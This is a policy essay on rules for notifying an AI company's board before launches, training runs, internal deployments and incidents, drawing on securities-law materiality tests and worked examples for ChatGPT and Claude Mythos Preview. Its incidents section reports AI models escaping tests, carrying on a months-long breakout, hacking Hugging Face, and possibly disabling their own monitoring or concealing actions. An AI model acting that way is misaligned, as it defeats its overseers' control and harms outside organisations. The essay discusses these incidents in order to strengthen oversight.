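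A trigger set relative to past training runs stays useful longer than a fixed one. Managers could notify the board before starting any training run larger than the largest one the directors already know about. This gives early warning of the company's biggest investments, but it won't cover a strong model trained with less compute. The board could add a lower figure for specialised models, as the executive order did. Its threshold for models trained mainly on genetic sequences was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

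### Training loss

Loss can also give early warning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A month earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

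Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. They worry, among other things, about gaming, and write that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would look weak when measured by perplexity because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

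That is a fair objection to a limit, but few managers would remove a letter from the alphabet just to avoid notifying the board. Pachocki also acknowledged that loss is hard to compare across companies. This hardly matters for a board, which only needs to compare its own company's models.

Recent figures from OpenAI show how a loss trigger might work. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the log-perplexity (a standard way to express loss) of models going back to GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose the rule required notice whenever a new model's log-perplexity was at least 0.05 lower than that of the last model reported to the board. Directors would have received a notice roughly every 27 months at the old pace and would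 receive one about every four months at the new pace, without anyone having to amend the rule.

The serious weakness of loss is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can improve it enormously. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), as Radar Digital reports. The tests behind the index had differing setups, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, a board that relied on loss could have been told about GPT-4.5 but not about o3, the stronger model.

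### Test results

Tests of the finished model avoid this problem because they measure what it can do. One option is to combine many tests into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on a method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, explains that the method borrows item response theory from exam design. The method places models and tests on one scale, so success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one. Not every model has to take every test, which helps when staff replace tests that have become too easy.

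A capability jump could then be a rise of, say, five points. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, the version that users called 3.6 scored 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, although all three had almost the same pretraining loss. The rise from 130 to 133 would not have required notice, but the rise to 140 would. The rule should measure the rise from the last model that the board received notice of. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a developer could improve its models three points at a time and never have to notify the board, however strong they became.

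An overall score can also barely move when a model gets much better at one dangerous ability, such as hacking. The rule therefore needs separate triggers for the abilities that worry the company most, which safety frameworks usually name already. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices act out the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Managers could notify the board when that difference reaches a level they set before the test.

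Evaluations can be unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to do what policies expected of them. Access to better evidence doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

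So notice shouldn't depend on a clear result. The rule could apply when a test result reaches the chosen level or when testers cannot rule out that the model has reached it. It should also apply when managers plan to release a model before staff finish the planned tests. Otherwise, managers could avoid sending a notice by testing less.

### Thresholds that managers expect to reach

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company meets it if AI models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly a major cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a doubling means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two.

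On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it told them that it had met the threshold, a decision it based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

A trigger that depended on a particular launch would have missed this. Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated one day before the second filing. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a director who read only the paperwork for the Mythos 5.2 launch could have got the wrong impression. Anthropic's directors probably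 did know, because a majority of a company's directors must sign its registration statement, but most developers don't have a pending share sale that would require one.

Waiting for an observed result would also have been risky. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the doubling in the policy. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. A rule that required notice only at 2.0 would have left the directors uninformed at 1.97, despite this disagreement. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it identified a previous significant acceleration only after it had happened.

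Managers can get around the word "expected" by not forming an expectation. To prevent this, the rule could require a written forecast before each major training run and at regular intervals in between. Managers would notify the board if the forecast showed that the company would probably reach a threshold before the next scheduled board report, or if the staff responsible could not rule it out.

Such forecasts are feasible. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict AI agents' test scores. Some predict scores directly from a model's release date or computing power, and others first predict a general measure of ability. The researchers backtested the methods by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results. A company could do the same with its own models and show the directors how far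 off its earlier forecasts had been.

### Use inside the company

If Axios is right about the unreleased models, the release and audience triggers may never apply to some of the most capable systems. Axios also reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Cotra and colleagues' chart of OpenAI's training loss includes an unreleased internal model, so outsiders have at least one direct sign that the company measures models it has not launched.

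Internal models also do consequential work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code is not necessarily better code, but a model that writes much of a developer's software could introduce a security flaw or influence how the company trains its next model, even if no customer ever uses it.

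A rule could require notice before "wide" internal deployment, but it shouldn't define "wide" by the number of employees with access, because one engineer can run a large team of AI agents. The model's permissions are a better guide. Managers could notify the board before a new model becomes available to staff in general, and before any model can change the company's code, training data or security settings without a person approving each change.

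Companies can reasonably object to going further and requiring notice before any employee uses a model. Staff have to use a model to find out what is wrong with it, and requiring notice first would slow that work for little benefit. A small testing group could therefore start without notice, as long as the company kept the model away from important systems.

Permissions can also widen gradually, with no single moment that looks like a deployment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic wants the public to see these figures, but they would be equally useful to directors. A board could receive them every quarter and require notice in between if, say, the share of research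 done by AI rose by more than ten percentage points.

### Incidents during testing

Managers can't give advance notice of an accident, but they can give notice before restarting the tests afterwards, because the restart is planned. A notification rule can therefore require them to tell the board immediately after a serious incident and again before they resume testing.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a definition can leave out a serious case. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

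OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted it to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing a stricter version of a law it had once opposed. The wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, and a board could adopt it now as a trigger for notice.

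That definition starts too late for a board, though. It would not cover a model that switched off its own monitoring, or one that escaped from a test and stayed on the company's network. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had carried on a breakout for months before the attack. If managers knew at the time, an earlier report could have let the directors ask why the tests were continuing. Kolt and colleagues include near misses in their list of what developers should report, and a board rule should too. It could apply whenever a model under test gets past a limit that staff set, or uses a system or account without permission, even if no harm follows.

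This will produce more reports as models improve. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. Managers should report immediately if an incident affects anyone outside the company or if a model tries to conceal what it did. Minor escapes that staff quickly contain can go on a regular list.

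### Would the notices swamp directors?

With so many triggers, a board might receive more notices than it could read and miss the one that matters.

To show roughly how serious this is, the table lists OpenAI's main public launches in the twelve months that began with ChatGPT, when its directors learned of things late. The selection and count are the author's own, and the list leaves out the many small changes that full release notes would include. The "new versions only" rule requires notice when a model has a new version name. The "combined" rule also requires notice for new abilities and wider classes of users, as described above.

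| Launch | New versions only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | – | Notice: open to anyone |
| ChatGPT Plus subscription, February 2023 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo for developers, March | Notice | Notice: new version |
| GPT-4, March | Notice | Notice: new version |
| ChatGPT plugins, limited test, March | – | Notice: acts on outside services |
| Plugins and web browsing for all Plus subscribers, May | – | Notice: wider users |
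| ChatGPT iPhone app, May | – | – |
| Function calling for developers, June | – | Notice: can call other software |
| GPT-4 for all paying developers, July | – | – |
| Code Interpreter for all Plus subscribers, July | – | Notice: wider users |
| ChatGPT Android app, July | – | – |
| Retraining of GPT-3.5 Turbo by customers, August | – | Notice: customers can alter the model |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, August | – | – |
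| Voice and image input, September | – | Notice: new inputs |
| DALL·E 3 image generator in ChatGPT, October | Notice | Notice: new version |
| GPT-4 Turbo and custom GPTs, November | Notice | Notice: new version |
| **Total** | **4** | **11** |

A rule that covered every launch on the list would have required 16 notices. A trigger at 10^26 operations would probably have required none, because outside estimates put even GPT-4 well below that level.

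Four notices a year would not burden directors, but they would not have included ChatGPT, the launch that prompted the directors' complaint. The combined rule would have included it and produced about one notice a month. If each took half an hour to read, a director would have spent five and a half hours on them over the year, which is a reasonable amount of time for someone who oversees an AI company.

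The objection is stronger now because developers move faster. Suppose a company in 2026 launches three times as much as OpenAI did in that earlier year. The combined rule would then produce 33 notices, 12 of them about new versions. If each new version also required separate notices for its training run, test results and internal deployment, the total would reach 69, or more than one a week, not counting notices about incidents. Part-time directors would struggle to give each one proper attention.

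Most of that increase comes from sending several memos about the same model. Managers could instead keep one file for each model and update it as the model moves from training to release. Each month, they could send the directors a list of launches planned for the next month, with a link to each file. They would need to send a separate message only for a capability jump, a safety threshold, a skipped review, an incident, a first opening to the general public, or a launch decided on after the last list went out.

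Managers still have to judge which items deserve a separate message, and they will sometimes get it wrong. But a launch they wrongly treat as routine will at least be on the monthly list. A director who saw "free chat page for GPT-3.5, open to everyone" on such a list in November 2022 could have asked about it before the screenshots appeared on Twitter.

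## Using materiality tests from corporate disclosure

Even with a good list of triggers, managers still have to judge which launches deserve a separate message to the board. Public companies make a similar judgment when they apply securities law's materiality test to decide what to tell investors. Copying that test word for word would serve a board badly, because it measures importance to people who buy, sell and vote shares. But some of the procedures around it, such as a deadline for deciding whether something is material, would suit a notification rule well.

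### The reasonable shareholder

The American definition comes from a takeover dispute. National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries and then proposed to acquire all of its assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc* (1976) opinion treats an omitted fact as material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" when voting. The fact must be likely to significantly alter the "total mix" of information that shareholders have, but it doesn't have to be enough to change the vote.

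A lower court had treated any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important as material. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. A board faces the same danger if managers report every small update. But the Court also wanted doubts resolved in the shareholders' favour, partly because managers control what the document contains. That argument is at least as strong for directors, who get most of their information from managers.

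The "total mix" is also a useful idea for a board. The document had not told TSC's shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court declined to call this omission material as a matter of law, because the document already disclosed National's 34 percent stake and its five nominees among TSC's ten directors. By the same test, OpenAI's directors may have known plenty about GPT-3.5 in November 2022, but the plan to open it to the general public would have been new information.

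### Events that may never happen

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the definition to an uncertain event, a possible merger. The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 it agreed to merge with Combustion Engineering, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure.

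The Court rejected that cut-off and held that materiality depends on the event's probability and its magnitude for the company. A court can judge probability from board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. It can judge magnitude from the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

Preparations for a launch provide similar evidence. If staff have reserved servers, drafted an announcement and set a tentative date, the launch is probable, even if an executive describes it as undecided. A notification rule could list these preparations as triggers so that managers can't put off notifying the board by delaying the formal decision.

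*Basic* does not supply a complete rule, however. The Court said materiality depends on balancing probability and magnitude, but it set no numerical threshold. It also kept materiality separate from the duty to disclose, so a company does not have to announce a fact just because it is material. A board rule therefore has to create the duty to notify as well as define what is significant.

### Why 5 percent is only a start

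Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, rejected exclusive reliance on this rule. The bulletin describes a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4 percent. Its managers and auditor conclude that this is acceptable because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The staff respond that a percentage can support a preliminary assumption but can't replace a full analysis.

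The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material. For example, the error might:

- hide a change in a trend
- turn a loss into a profit
- affect compliance with a regulation or contract
- increase managers' pay
- concern a part of the business that the company has called important

The staff also want companies to consider the combined effect of several small errors. They warn managers against deliberately misstating earnings by just under the threshold, since the effort suggests that the managers think investors would care.

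The bulletin covers errors in financial statements and expressly leaves aside events that matter to investors for non-financial reasons. It is also a staff interpretation, not a Commission rule. Drafters can therefore use it as a helpful analogy, but not as legal authority on product launches.

Managers can also use qualitative judgment to excuse large errors. In correspondence with the SEC, they often argue that an error well above 5 percent is immaterial, for instance because profits were unusually low that year, and the SEC generally defers to them. A board that wants a numerical threshold for notification to be binding should not let managers override it with qualitative arguments.

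### A deadline for deciding

Listed American companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular financial reports. Under Item 1.05, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An unscrupulous company could therefore try to gain time by putting off the decision.

The SEC (2023) tried to close this loophole in Item 1.05 by requiring companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. It had originally proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies objected that they might have to judge too early. If a board committee makes the decision, deliberately postponing its meeting counts as unreasonable delay. So does extending the company's internal deadlines to put off a decision about an ongoing incident. A company also may not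 wait for complete information if it already knows enough to tell that the incident is material.

The SEC declined to set a numerical trigger for these reports. A data theft might look small financially and still be material because it harms customers or other people. This is the closest the American rules discussed here come to the concerns of an AI company's board, although the SEC considers that harm only as it affects the company.

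In April 2026, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly, according to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026). Companies were still reporting under it that summer. *Cybersecurity Incidents* cites a report that River Financial Corp filed on June 25 and later amended three times.

Many companies also report incidents that they consider immaterial. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that they increasingly do so under Item 8.01, a voluntary category. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, Upbound Group did this in 2026, calling its incidents "not material" on the current facts and promising to reassess if the facts changed. That is a good model for a manager who decides that a launch doesn't need a separate notice.

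Free Writings (2022), a guide to the form, explains that Item 1.01 requires a company to report a material agreement made outside the ordinary course of business, or a material amendment to one. The usual deadline is again four business days. SEC (2017) staff guidance applies the item to agreements made by subsidiaries. A drafter at OpenAI should likewise cover subsidiaries, because the nonprofit parent's directors need to hear about launches by the for-profit company.

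A board rule should not copy two other features of Item 1.01. First, Item 1.01 exempts agreements made in the ordinary course of business. Releasing models is an AI developer's ordinary business, so a similar exemption would cover nearly every launch. Second, SEC staff say a company need not file under Item 1.01 when an agreement becomes material only after signing, although it must attach the agreement to a later periodic report. A board rule should require developers to reassess materiality if a launch outgrows its forecasts, as ChatGPT did within days.

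### Size tests in Britain and final events in the EU

The UK relies more on numbers. Under the UK Listing Rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority rewrote in July 2024, a deal is significant if it reaches 25 percent on any of several size tests. One test divides the price of the deal by the market value of the company's shares, and another divides the gross assets involved by the company's own gross assets. Shareholders used to vote on deals of this size. Now the company generally only has to announce the terms, though shareholders must still vote on a reverse takeover, in which a company buys a business as large as itself or larger.

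The reform replaced an approval right with a duty to inform, partly because votes made British companies slower and less attractive bidders. Managers at AI companies would make the same argument against board approval of launches. The UK example also shows that lawmakers can keep a clear threshold while requiring less of companies that cross it. But the UK duty begins once the parties have agreed the terms, and a board that wants to influence a launch would need to be told earlier.

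The EU has moved further towards late disclosure. Companies used to have to announce an intermediate step in a merger or other long process if that step was itself important enough to count as inside information, unless they met the conditions for a delay. Since June 5, 2026, Article 17 of the amended Market Abuse Regulation has required them to announce only the final event. They must keep the earlier steps confidential until then, and insiders still may not trade on that information.

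That is sensible for investors, whom a string of provisional announcements could confuse, but it would defeat the purpose of board notification.

### Why directors need a different test

Securities rules can tolerate reports after the event much more easily than a board can, because investors can still sell their shares days after a cyberattack. Once a model has launched, directors can no longer ask for another week of testing first.

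Investors also care mainly about the value of their shares. A launch might expose outsiders to serious harm without costing the developer much, particularly if nobody could prove which model had contributed. It might also make a lot of money while undermining a charity's mission. Either problem would carry little weight under securities law's materiality test unless it was likely to affect the company's business or its shareholders' decisions.

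Some of the strongest objections to public disclosure are much weaker when applied to telling a board. Companies told the SEC that announcing an ongoing cyberattack could tip off the attackers or attract new ones. Item 1.05 allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. But directors owe the company confidentiality, so managers can tell them about a security flaw or an unfinished product without making it public.

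A test for board notice could adapt the words of *TSC* as follows:

> A planned event is significant if it crosses any figure in the attached schedule, or if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable director would consider it important in deciding whether to question, delay or stop it. The director must consider harm to people outside the company and the company's mission, as well as financial value.

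The rule should name the person who applies this test, preferably the general counsel or the head of safety rather than the executive in charge of the launch. If OpenAI's rules had allowed only its general counsel to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from review, and required the exemption to be in writing, Mira Murati could have checked Altman's claim against a document.

That person also needs a deadline for deciding whether a launch is significant, such as three business days after staff propose a launch date. Item 1.05 sets no fixed number of days for reaching a decision, presumably because companies can't predict when a cyberattack will happen. A board can be stricter because companies plan their launches. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the company should treat the launch as significant and send the notice.

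When a company decides that a launch is *not* significant, it should explain why in writing. One paragraph is usually enough to give the main facts, the estimates behind the decision and the change that would reopen it, such as ten times the expected number of users. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee suggested that companies disclose the main factors behind a finding that an incident is material. For a board, the reasons behind a negative finding are more valuable, because directors will hear least about those launches.

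The named person will sometimes misjudge what is significant. Securities law gives companies limited protection from liability when they miss the deadline for certain Form 8-K items that require a rapid judgment about materiality. A board could similarly promise not to punish an honest mistake if the person decided on time and recorded the reasons. Otherwise the person's safest course would be to call everything significant, and the board would receive the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about.

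### Two launches worked through

The tests give quite different results for ChatGPT in November 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which has unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Numbers marked "assumed" in the calculations below are illustrative, and neither company has published them.

**Revenue test.** This adapts the British size tests and the accountants' 5 percent:

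Size of launch = expected yearly revenue or cost of the launch ÷ company's yearly revenue

ChatGPT was free, so cost is the better measure. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had expected slightly less than $30 million of revenue in 2022. According to The Atlantic, employees had a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Soon after the launch, Altman put the cost of a chat at a few cents, which engineers could have estimated beforehand. With five cents per chat (assumed) and five chats per user per week (assumed), the calculation is:

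100,000 users × 5 chats × 52 weeks × $0.05 = $1.3 million

$1.3 million ÷ $30 million = 4.3 percent

ChatGPT would have fallen well short of a 25 percent threshold and just short of a 5 percent one. Assuming six chats a week instead of five would raise the result to 5.2 percent, so someone could have avoided a notice by guessing slightly lower. With the million users that ChatGPT reached within a week, the result would be 43 percent.

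Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of free usage for Mythos Preview, or at most about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate it had reported in February 2026. The real cost was presumably lower because the company counted the usage at its own prices. The revenue test would not have required notice of the launch at either threshold.

**Probability and magnitude.** A company can turn the balancing in *Basic* into a formula, though the Court did not:

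Expected size = probability of the outcome × magnitude of the outcome

Suppose that in November 2022 ChatGPT had a 1 percent chance of leading to $1 billion a year in revenue. In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI was forecasting $1 billion in revenue for the whole company in 2024. The expected revenue from ChatGPT would then be $10 million a year, or 33 percent of OpenAI's 2022 revenue, so the launch would have required notice at either threshold.

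Five percent of OpenAI's revenue was $1.5 million, which is 0.15 percent of $1 billion, or about 1 in 670. Under this test, managers would have had to notify the board if they thought the chance of success was better than that, even if nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity. A manager who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would still not have had to notify the board.

For Mythos Preview, the most important outcome is a serious cyberattack by someone who steals or misuses the model. If the attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would do $10 billion of damage, roughly the White House's estimate for NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread around the world in 2017, the expected harm would be $10 million. That is 0.07 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so a 5 percent threshold would not have required notice.

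The formula produces this absurd result because it depends on company size. Five percent of $14 billion is $700 million, so Anthropic's managers could have accepted a 7 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster without telling the board. OpenAI's managers in 2022 would have had to report the same disaster at a probability of about 1 in 6,700. In *Basic*, the Court was right to consider magnitude in light of the whole company, because a $10 million loss matters less to shareholders of a larger firm. But a developer's size does not reduce the harm to the victims of a cyberattack.

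The threshold for harm to outsiders should be a fixed dollar amount. If the board set it at, for example, $1 million of expected harm, Mythos Preview would have required notice because its expected harm is ten times that. ChatGPT probably would not have, because a 1 percent chance of $10 million in harm (both figures are assumed) gives an expected harm of $100,000.

**Qualitative list.** Several factors in the SEC staff's bulletin translate easily to a launch. The person applying the test could consider whether:

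- the launch could affect compliance with a law, a contract or a published safety commitment
- the company has called this kind of product central to its future or mission
- the main forecasts are rough guesses
- a decision-maker stands to gain personally from the timing
- directors would misunderstand a trend if they did not know about the launch

ChatGPT fits at least two of these, because the forecasts were guesses and a charity that wanted to bring AI to humanity was about to make it available to anyone with a web browser. Mythos Preview fits the first three, because Anthropic had published a safety policy on severe risks, described safety as its purpose and could only guess what attackers might do with the model. A reasonable director would very likely have wanted to hear about both.

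| Test | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test, 25% threshold | 4.3%: no notice | 0.7%: no notice |
| Revenue test, 5% threshold | 4.3%: no notice, narrowly | 0.7%: no notice |
| Probability × magnitude, 5% of revenue | 33%: notice | 0.07%: no notice |
| Probability × harm to outsiders, $1 million | $100,000: no notice | $10 million: notice |
| Qualitative list | Notice | Notice |

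The qualitative list does best here, but it would also catch launches that hardly matter. When OpenAI released the ChatGPT iPhone app in May 2023, ChatGPT was already central to the company's future, so the app fits one item on the list. Yet it only gave the same public another way to use the same product. Simply counting the items that apply would therefore be a mistake. A sensible person would write a sentence explaining why the app did not need a separate notice.

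### Hindsight and very small chances

The assumed 1 percent for ChatGPT is open to objection because everyone now knows that ChatGPT succeeded, which makes it easy to pick a probability that makes the test work. The break-even figure is therefore more trustworthy than the expected size. It shows how confident a manager would have had to be to stay silent, without anyone having to reconstruct what the chance really was.

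Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. If a risky launch causes no harm, managers may conclude that the risk was small and skip the next notice. To learn from its decisions, a board should judge them on the estimates written down at the time. The betting pool is useful evidence because the employees made their guesses before they knew the answer.

Severe harms are harder to estimate than commercial success because there are few past cases. Under the rule of three, a statistical approximation, one can be 95 percent confident that an event's probability per trial is below about 3 ÷ *n* if it has not happened in *n* independent trials. A developer with 50 comparable releases and no disaster could therefore say only that the chance of one per release was probably below 6 percent. To support a figure below 1 in 10,000 on this evidence alone, it would need 30,000 releases without a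 disaster.

Developers have other evidence, such as test results and the strength of their safeguards, that can justify a much lower estimate. But the releases in a developer's record are not really comparable, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. For Mythos Preview, a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives $10 million of expected harm, which is above the $1 million threshold, while 1 in 100,000 gives $100,000, which is below it. It is doubtful that anyone could reliably tell the two probabilities apart.

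Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can also lead to too much notice. If someone assumes a large enough catastrophe, even a spelling correction in a chatbot has a high expected harm. The formula can therefore justify notifying the board of everything or nothing, depending on who estimates the probabilities and harms.

A better test for severe harm would ignore probability and set a threshold for severity. California's SB 53 already has one in its definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Managers could notify the board whenever safety staff can describe a credible way for the launch to contribute to harm on that scale and cannot rule it out. The spelling correction would not require notification because it has no credible way to cause such harm. Mythos Preview would easily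 meet this test, but ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 probably would not.

### Bright lines or judgment

The Supreme Court gave the classic argument against bright lines in *Basic*, writing that a rule that makes one fact decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive". The revenue test in the worked example was underinclusive because it missed both launches. Managers also have an incentive to stay just below a fixed figure, and the figure goes out of date as the company grows. A threshold of 25 percent of revenue is $7.5 million when revenue is $30 million, but $3.5 billion when revenue is $14 billion.

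But the Court was deciding what counts as material when shareholders sue over misleading statements. A judge or jury can spend months on that question, with evidence from both sides and no launch date to meet. An executive deciding whether to notify the board may have only an afternoon, and may badly want the answer to be no. Judgment is least reliable in that situation, and bad faith is hard to prove afterwards. It is much easier to prove that an executive ignored a rule requiring notice before any public launch.

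Unnecessary notices to a board also do much less harm than unnecessary disclosures under securities law, where an announcement can move the share price and expose the company to a lawsuit. A board can therefore set its notification thresholds fairly low.

The two methods work best together if judgment can add notices but not remove them. When a launch crosses a bright line, managers must notify the board without exception. When it doesn't, the named person applies the reasonable-director test and either sends a notice anyway or writes down why not. This differs from the SEC staff's approach to accounting errors, where qualitative factors can make a small error material but can also, in practice, excuse a large one.

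ChatGPT would have crossed the bright line for a first release to the general public, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the one for severe harm. The reasonable-director test would be left for launches that the schedule's drafters did not anticipate. The board should update the schedule whenever a launch meets that test but none of the schedule's figures.

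## Covering deployments by partners

A board can give orders only to its own company's managers, so OpenAI's directors couldn't have ordered Microsoft to report its test of GPT-4 in India. A notification rule can bind partners only through contracts. The rule can forbid managers to hand over a model until the partner has agreed to share its plans, and require managers to tell the board what they learn. In some deployments, such as classified military work, the developer learns almost nothing after the handover, so its directors need to hear about the plan beforehand.

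### What the developer can know

A *cloud reseller* rents out the model from its own data centres. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses before April 2026, when Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. The developer knows when it delivers a new model to a reseller, but the contract determines whether it later sees who the customers are and what they do.

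An *investor* may build the developer's model into its own products, as Microsoft did with Bing. The developer knows which models the investor may use, but the investor chooses the product, the countries and the launch date.

A government contractor adds another party to the deployment, because the contractor's customer decides what to do with the model. Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* that Palantir, a data analysis company, was the Pentagon's main channel for Anthropic's Claude. Palantir and Anthropic became partners in 2024.

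The developer can also publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without telling the developer.

| Route | What the developer knows beforehand | What it can see afterwards | Latest useful moment for board notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reseller | Delivery date and sales terms | Sales totals; customers and uses if the contract provides for it | Before delivery of each new model |
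| Investor's products | Models covered by the licence; product plans if the investor shares them | Public features; other data if the contract provides for it | Before the investor gets access, and again before a significant new product |
| Government contractor | Contractor, model version and permitted uses | Little or nothing in classified work | Before delivery |
| Downloadable weights | The model's test results, but not its future users | Download counts and public reports | Before publication |

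On every route, the developer has the most control just before it hands over the model. A rule that required notice only at the partner's launch would often inform directors too late.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI have published

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and published a summary each time. Under the October terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the for-profit company and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Those rights include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies don't say in the October summary who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

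Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The summary's examples of this research include models meant only for internal deployment. A partner might gain access to a model that OpenAI never intends to release, although these rights don't necessarily allow Microsoft to put such a model into a product. A board rule should treat that transfer as a separate event.

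The April revision made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's products will still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what the products need. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the same arrangement.

Neither the October nor the April summary mentions joint safety review, notice before a partner's launch, or a right to suspend a deployment. The companies may well have such terms, since the summaries are short announcements and the Deployment Safety Board could have its own documents. But the summaries give more detail about the order in which products reach cloud services than about the safety checks beforehand.

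The Azure-first term could still help OpenAI's directors. Microsoft can hardly judge whether it can support a product without advance notice, so OpenAI's managers presumably tell Microsoft about many launches before they are public. The managers could send the directors the same information on the same day, since it would be hard to defend telling a minority shareholder about a launch before telling the board.

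### Terms that carry the duty across

The partner should agree not to expose any users to a model until the developer clears it in writing. "Users" should include people in a small trial, because otherwise a partner could decide that a test like the one in India doesn't count as a launch. The developer's managers should not clear a model until they have finished the safety review and given the directors any required notice.

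The partner should also give notice before it offers the model for a new kind of use or in a new region. A new region can matter even when the product stays the same, because safeguards tested mainly in English may work less well in another language.

The developer and the partner each need a named safety contact and a deputy. The developer's contact can be the same person who decides which launches are significant.

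The partner should keep logs of which model version it used, where, for what purpose and from what date. The logs don't need to contain customers' prompts. The developer could use them to find out whether the partner had deployed a model without clearance, even if the developer couldn't watch the deployment as it happened.

Finally, the developer needs a right to suspend a partner's deployment. This right is more practical if it lets managers block new customers, a particular feature or the next version while existing customers carry on. Cutting off everything at once would be so disruptive that managers would hardly ever do it.

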